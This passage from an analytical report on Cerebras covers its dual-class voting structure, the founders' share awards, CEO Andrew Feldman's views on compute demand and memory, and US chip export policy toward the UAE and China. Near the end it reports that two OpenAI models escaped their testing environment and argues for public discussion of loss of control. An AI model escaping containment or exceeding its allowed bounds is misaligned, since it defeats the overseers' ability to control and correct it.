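| Sean Lie | 2.8% |

No single holder comes close to control. The three venture firms on the board have about 25% of the votes between them, three times as many as Feldman and Lie together. Fidelity and Alpha Wave bring the investors' total to about 42%, and adding Feldman and Lie brings it to just over half. Employees, smaller investors and the other founders hold most of the rest. This spread is unusual for a company with 20-vote shares, which often let a founder outvote everyone else. At Cerebras they keep public shareholders from outvoting the early shareholders as a group.

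Abu Dhabi has a small indirect share of these votes. Alpha Wave, a New York investment firm, holds 12.1 million Class B shares. About 8.1 million of them belong to Alpha Wave Ventures II, a fund whose general partner is a joint venture between Alpha Wave and Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The fund has about 4.3% of the votes. In September 2024, during the CFIUS review of G42, the fund bought $45.0 million of preferred shares at $14.66 each, the price G42 had agreed to pay. Those shares now carry 20 votes each, while G42's carry none. The stake is too small to control the company, and Lunate shares control of the fund's general partner with Alpha Wave.

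The Class N terms have also changed since the first filing. The 2026 prospectus describes automatic conversion into Class A when the owner transfers a share, and no longer mentions a right to convert at will. If these are the full terms, G42 and OpenAI can pass voting shares on to a buyer but cannot easily vote the shares themselves.

#### How control could shift

A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, and so loses 19 of its 20 votes. Some transfers are exempt, such as those for a founder's estate planning. Each sale increases the voting power of those who keep their Class B shares. If the five large investors sold all their shares and nobody else sold any, Feldman's share of the votes would rise from 5.4% to about 9%. In the extreme case where everyone except Feldman and Lie converted, the two would go from 8% of the votes to about 60%, while owning roughly 7% of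 the company. Venture funds eventually have to return money to their own investors, so control is likely to shift towards the founders if they keep their shares.

The charter limits how long this can last. A founder's Class B shares convert if he dies or becomes incapacitated, or six months after he has left both his job at the company and its board. All remaining Class B shares convert six months after the last founder has gone. The charter names Feldman, Lie, Fricker and James as founders for this purpose, but not Lauterbach.

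The directors' staggered terms slow any attempt to take over the board. Shareholders elect two directors a year for three-year terms and can remove a director early only for cause. Only the board can fill a vacancy or change the number of seats. A group with a majority of the votes would therefore need to win at two annual meetings, in 2027 and 2028, to replace four of the six directors. It could not call a special meeting to speed this up, because only a majority of the board or the chairman, chief executive or president can do so, and Feldman holds all three offices. Changing the charter takes two-thirds of the votes.

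Feldman's position therefore depends more on his offices and the board's support than on his own shares. His term as a director is among the first to expire, in 2027, and the large investors could vote him out if enough other Class B holders joined them. The board can also dismiss him as chief executive without a shareholder vote.

### The founders' share awards

In February 2026 the board gave Feldman and Lie share awards that depend on the company's market value. Feldman can receive up to 5.7 million shares and Lie up to 3.3 million, in three equal parts, when the value reaches $75 billion, $150 billion and $250 billion. The awards could begin to vest six months after the offering and expire after nine years. Feldman must still be chief executive when a part vests, and Lie must still be chief technology officer or hold a higher post. The shares will be Class B, so the full awards would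 add 180 million votes, close to 5% of the total.

The way Cerebras measures market value makes the targets harder to reach. It multiplies the price of a Class A share by the number of Class A shares only, and takes the average over 90 trading days. With the 34.5 million Class A shares sold in the offering, reaching $75 billion would take a price of about $2,170. If every existing share were Class A, about $335 would be enough, but even then the price of 20 November would have to quadruple to reach the first target. The targets become easier as early investors sell and their shares convert, even if the company is worth no more. OpenAI's warrant uses a simpler measure that counts every class. If the company is sold, how much of the awards the founders receive depends on the price per share in the deal.

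Other awards depend only on staying in the job. Feldman received 743,902 shares that vest over four or five years, worth about $61 million at the November price, and Lie received 495,426, worth about $41 million. The larger part of each award was meant to raise the two men's holdings to the level of the top tenth of comparable founders. Cerebras valued Feldman's total pay for 2025 at $11.8 million and Lie's at $11.6 million, nearly all of it in shares.

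## What Cerebras's executives say about compute, export controls and AI risk

Andrew Feldman is the company's main public voice on these subjects. He speaks more loosely in interviews than Cerebras does in its filings, where a misleading statement can bring lawsuits from shareholders. In a May 2026 podcast interview, he called the huge OpenAI order an advantage rather than a concentration risk, according to Huxiu's *AI数据中心永远不够用？* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial transcript. In the prospectus it published the same month, Cerebras warns investors about its dependence on OpenAI.

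### Building behind demand

Feldman has argued that AI is not in a bubble. On 13 November 2025 he told Investment Reports (2025) that bubbles lack earnings to support them, whereas the largest AI infrastructure companies were reporting extraordinary profits. On 14 May 2026, the day Cerebras listed, he called demand for AI chips "not speculative" (Nolan and Goldman, 2026).

He made the case at greater length on 20VC, a venture capital podcast, in an episode published on 26 May 2026. Podcast Digest's *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman on the Future of Data Centres* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies are "building behind demand", whereas railway builders in the 1880s and fibre-optic companies in the 1990s built far ahead of demand and hoped that customers would come. He said that Cerebras had a $25 billion backlog, and that Nvidia and AMD had backlogs too, because nobody could build data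 centres fast enough.

A backlog shows that customers have signed contracts, but it is weaker evidence that people will eventually pay for all that computing. Most of Cerebras's backlog comes from OpenAI, so it mainly reflects one company's forecast of its own growth. Feldman said on the podcast that the great skill of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is to project demand a year or two ahead and sign contracts while others hesitate. If Altman has overestimated demand, Cerebras will suffer too. Its prospectus says that its data centre contracts run longer than most of its inference contracts and are hard to end early, so it could be left paying for space it cannot fill.

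When Cerebras reported its first results as a public company in June 2026, it forecast that its core gross margin would fall from 46.5% to between 36% and 38% in the next quarter because it could not get enough data centre space. Feldman called it "a grand irony" that after so much invention "buildings are the limiting factor" (Dina, 2026, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*). The company was still short of space in November, according to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026).

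The shortage has also made Cerebras late in supplying OpenAI. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Shouldn’t be allowed to talk in public’*, Cerebras reported in its latest quarterly filing that it is behind on the capacity it owes, and the delays could last into 2027. Cerebras could lose the agreement if it misses delivery dates. At Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference on 7 December 2026, Feldman blamed the construction industry. He said he knew of no data centre project that was running on time, and that builders in Wyoming were flying in electricians from Denver.

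The prospectus gives some reasons more specific to Cerebras. Its machines need liquid cooling, fast networking and a strong power supply, so many sites need long and expensive refitting. The company also admits that it has little experience judging data centre providers, has hired some that proved unsatisfactory and has had disputes with them. An industry-wide shortage probably explains most, but not all, of the delay.

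Feldman's account of the main bottleneck has changed. In November 2025 he named electricity and skilled people. In May 2026 he put factory space at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Cerebras's wafers, first and memory second, and said he thought power might be the ultimate limit. Since June he has mostly talked about buildings. These answers are compatible, since a company can run short of buildings this year and electricity later, but they make it hard to tell from his remarks which shortage will last.

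### Memory and speed

GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make. Feldman said in May that prices had risen four- or fivefold in some cases. He argued that manufacturers cannot add a little capacity at a time because they have to build a $40 billion factory, which takes five years. He therefore expects shortages for at least the next several years.

Cerebras gains from this memory shortage because its chips use a different type of memory, SRAM, which TSMC makes as part of the wafer. Feldman called this a structural advantage, and on price it probably is. But SRAM takes up space on the wafer, so Cerebras depends more heavily on TSMC's factory capacity, which Feldman ranks as scarcer than memory.

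His other main claim is that customers pay for speed. At the RAISE Summit in July 2026, he said that Cerebras was "10, 15, 20, 30 times faster than GPUs" (SiliconANGLE, *Inference speed gives Cerebras edge in AI infrastructure*, 2026). The company's written claim is up to 15 times, half the top of that range, though the prospectus mentions far larger gains for some unusual workloads. In their letter, the founders compare going back to slow AI with going back to slow internet.

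OpenAI's order is good evidence that at least one very large customer will pay for fast answers. *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes two limits on this market. Roughly half of all requests from coding agents are longer than Cerebras's systems accept, and data centre operators want to serve many users on the same hardware because that lowers the cost of each token.

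Both limits come from memory. Besides the model's weights, a system has to store a cache for each user, which is a record of the text processed so far. Google can link 1,152 of its TPU 8i chips into one system with 331.8 terabytes of shared memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 0.3% of that and leaves nearly all the rest for users' caches. On Cerebras's hardware, the same model's weights would fill 23 wafers, with the caches needing more. Fast inference is therefore probably a premium part of the market, although demand for it currently exceeds what Cerebras can supply.

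### Which sales need a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups. Since October 2023 American companies have needed a licence to send certain advanced chips, including components of Cerebras's machines, to several of these groups. One of them, D:4, included the UAE. Another, D:5, includes China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers sales to companies headquartered in D:5 countries, even if they take delivery elsewhere. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Wise (2026) explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

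Cerebras has licences to export its CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 computers to G42 and MBZUAI in the UAE, according to the prospectus. Under the licences, Cerebras and its customers must take strict measures to prevent the machines from being diverted to people who should not have them. BIS can revoke a licence if either side breaks the conditions, even after Cerebras has built the machines. The company concedes that it cannot be sure its customers and other third parties have complied with the rules.

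The US has loosened its policy towards the UAE in stages. In January 2025, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but later said it would not enforce the framework. The two countries signed an AI partnership in May 2025, during President Trump's visit. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, a group of countries that receive favourable treatment. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* presents this change as building on the partnership.

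Even with the new group, exporters of AI chips still need a licence unless the recipient is on a separate list of approved organisations, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 are on that list, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. American companies operating in the UAE no longer need licences either. According to Middle East AI News, they include OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so the biggest customers Cerebras has signed since late 2025 could all install Cerebras machines there.

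Whether the approval covers MBZUAI, which supplied most of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, is less clear. The approval covers UAE government agencies, but not state-owned corporations, contractors or recipients of government grants unless BIS lists them separately. A university could belong to either group. Until this is settled, Cerebras may still need the licence it already holds for MBZUAI.

Export licensing has traditionally depended on where a machine goes and who receives it. Cerebras now earns about twice as much from its cloud business as from hardware, so rules about who may use a machine remotely are becoming more important to it. The prospectus mentions a January 2024 BIS proposal that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some who train large models. It also mentions the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that could restrict outsiders'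 access to Cerebras's computers.

BIS then issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. It covers advanced chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and adds licensing requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to International Business Times' *US Moves To Block China's Remote Access To Nvidia Chips* (2026). The UAE is not among the five. Cerebras leases data centres in the United States and Canada and is expanding to other countries, where it will have to check more carefully who its customers are.

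### China, the Gulf and Taiwan

Feldman opposed selling chips to China well before the listing. The title of 20VC's 24 March podcast episode with him, *AI Chip Wars* (2025), includes the words "Shouldn't Sell To Them". That November he described AI as a race with China, linked it to military drones and said the United States had to keep its lead in AI and robotics to remain the leading power.

He returned to the subject in the May 2026 interview, which Huxiu summarised on 7 June. According to Huxiu's paraphrase, China's armed forces would inevitably use the most advanced chips, making future American military action more costly, so ideally nobody should sell them to China. The show notes for 20VC's *Cerebras CEO on the Future of Data Centres, Token Costs and Memory* (2026) confirm that he holds this view, and list "Why Jensen [Huang, Nvidia's founder] and Nvidia are wrong to sell chips to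 China" among the topics. Huxiu's summary is less reliable on details. It names OpenAI as the buyer in a deal for Elon Musk's computing capacity, while the show notes name Anthropic.

Feldman also accepted that controls push China to develop its own chips, and said that both arguments had merit. The disagreement is about whether controls weaken China's military and AI companies now more than they strengthen its chip industry later. He favored controls and thought it reasonable for American chip companies to earn somewhat less as a result. American policy had recently loosened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

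Cerebras has little to lose from this position. None of the large customers it has disclosed is Chinese, and a ban would take more business from Nvidia than from Cerebras. By December Feldman was less willing to criticise his rival. When an interviewer at the Fortune conference asked whether Huang had become a national security risk, Feldman replied, "Can we talk about something else?" Cerebras and Nvidia had announced their collaboration six days earlier. He may still hold the same view but have a new reason not to voice it.

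Cerebras has much more at stake in the Gulf. 20VC's *Cerebras CEO, Andrew Feldman on Why Raise $1BN and Delay the IPO* (2025) covers why 80% of the company's revenue came from the UAE. A month later, Feldman praised the Trump administration for recognising that "we must provide AI capacity to allies".

The argument for supplying Abu Dhabi but not China is that the UAE will build AI data centres whether or not the chips are American. If they are, American companies earn the money, and Washington can set security conditions and threaten to cut off supplies. If Washington refuses to allow the sales, the UAE may buy elsewhere. Cerebras warns in its prospectus that export licensing could send its customers to suppliers in China, Europe or Israel. BIS also had military reasons for the July rule. Baker McKenzie lists the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its role in Operation Epic Fury,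 the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026.

The main objection is that chips, or access to them, can reach China through a friendly country. G42's former ties to Huawei raised this concern in the CFIUS review. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, twice the capacity that OpenAI first ordered from Cerebras. Intermediaries can also sell access without moving any hardware. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of renting American chips to Chinese companies, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

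Senator Elizabeth Warren raised national security objections to the July rule and called on the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify. The rule promises favourable review of applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company with ties to President Trump's family.

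Supporters reply that the UAE has committed itself to effective export controls, a point BIS cites in its reasons for the rule. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that only the UAE government and approved companies get licence-free access. Talal Al Kaissi is the chief executive of Core42, one of the main beneficiaries of the UAE's new status. He argues that the change will strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

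The known cases of leakage do not involve Cerebras or the UAE, and Cerebras's machines are probably harder to smuggle than GPUs, because there are far fewer of them and each needs special cooling. Remote access is more difficult to control than smuggling, because an inspector can check that a computer is still in Abu Dhabi but needs records of customers and their owners to establish who is using it. The case for Gulf sales depends on whether BIS keeps checking those records now that G42 no longer has to apply for licences. The April 2027 expiry date gives BIS one opportunity to check them.

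Cerebras depends on Taiwan for its wafers, which TSMC makes. Feldman told Investment Reports that "we manufacture in the U.S.", but he presumably meant the finished computers. In May 2026 he said that the United States relied too heavily on TSMC and had lost a whole network of suppliers when it let chipmaking move abroad. He proposed exempting TSMC's American factories from local rules for 20 years so that the company could build to the same standards as in Taiwan. The exemption would help Cerebras if those factories made its wafers, but new factories take years to build, and Feldman considers progress so far inadequate.

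### Warnings about AI, and opposition to data centres

At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2026, Feldman complained that fear was overshadowing AI's potential benefits, such as better cancer treatment. He was responding to concerns ranging from AI systems breaking out of containment to predictions that AI could threaten humanity before 2030, according to *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears* (Mullick, 2026). But he also said that powerful technologies can always fall into the hands of bad people and that "we have to regulate it reasonably".

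It is unclear which rules he would call reasonable. He has been scathing about Europe, which he thinks responds to new technology first with fear, then regulation, then taxes. That suggests he prefers light rules.

On 7 December he said more bluntly that some people in the industry, "particularly on the model side", should not be allowed to talk in public because "they just manage to scare people".

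The best answer to Feldman comes from OpenAI, Cerebras's largest customer. It disclosed in 2026 that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment, as the host Sebastian Mallaby recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. This had already happened when Feldman treated breaking containment as one of the scare stories. A developer that kept such an event quiet to avoid alarming people would deny lawmakers the facts they need for the reasonable regulation he wants.

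Feldman's remark about bad people also misses this kind of risk, because it concerns people who misuse a powerful tool to do harm. A model may leave its test environment without anyone having asked it to. One escape is a good reason for developers to keep talking about loss of control in public. It does not establish that AI will destroy humanity, and Feldman can fairly ask for better evidence from those who predict that.

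Feldman has a practical reason to care about public fear of AI. In May he said local opposition was blocking about 40% of approved data centres. In December he argued that warnings about lost jobs and human extinction turn into hostility towards data centres because people can point at a data centre but not at AI. At both autumn conferences he also blamed the industry for dealing badly with local communities.

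The prospectus explains restrictions on data centres by citing energy use, environmental impact and the cost of power. Feldman said in October that countries such as Canada, Norway and Sweden were trying to attract data centres, and people there hear the same warnings about AI. Local residents may not agree with their governments, but the contrast suggests that fear of AI is at most part of the explanation.

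Feldman's own approach to a small town in Texas, where Cerebras will rent a new data centre, also fits the ordinary explanations better. He told the Fortune audience that he had called the mayor and offered to stop the project if the town did not want it. The mayor wanted it, and Feldman then asked the builder to give the high school a football field and pay its electricity bill for ten years.
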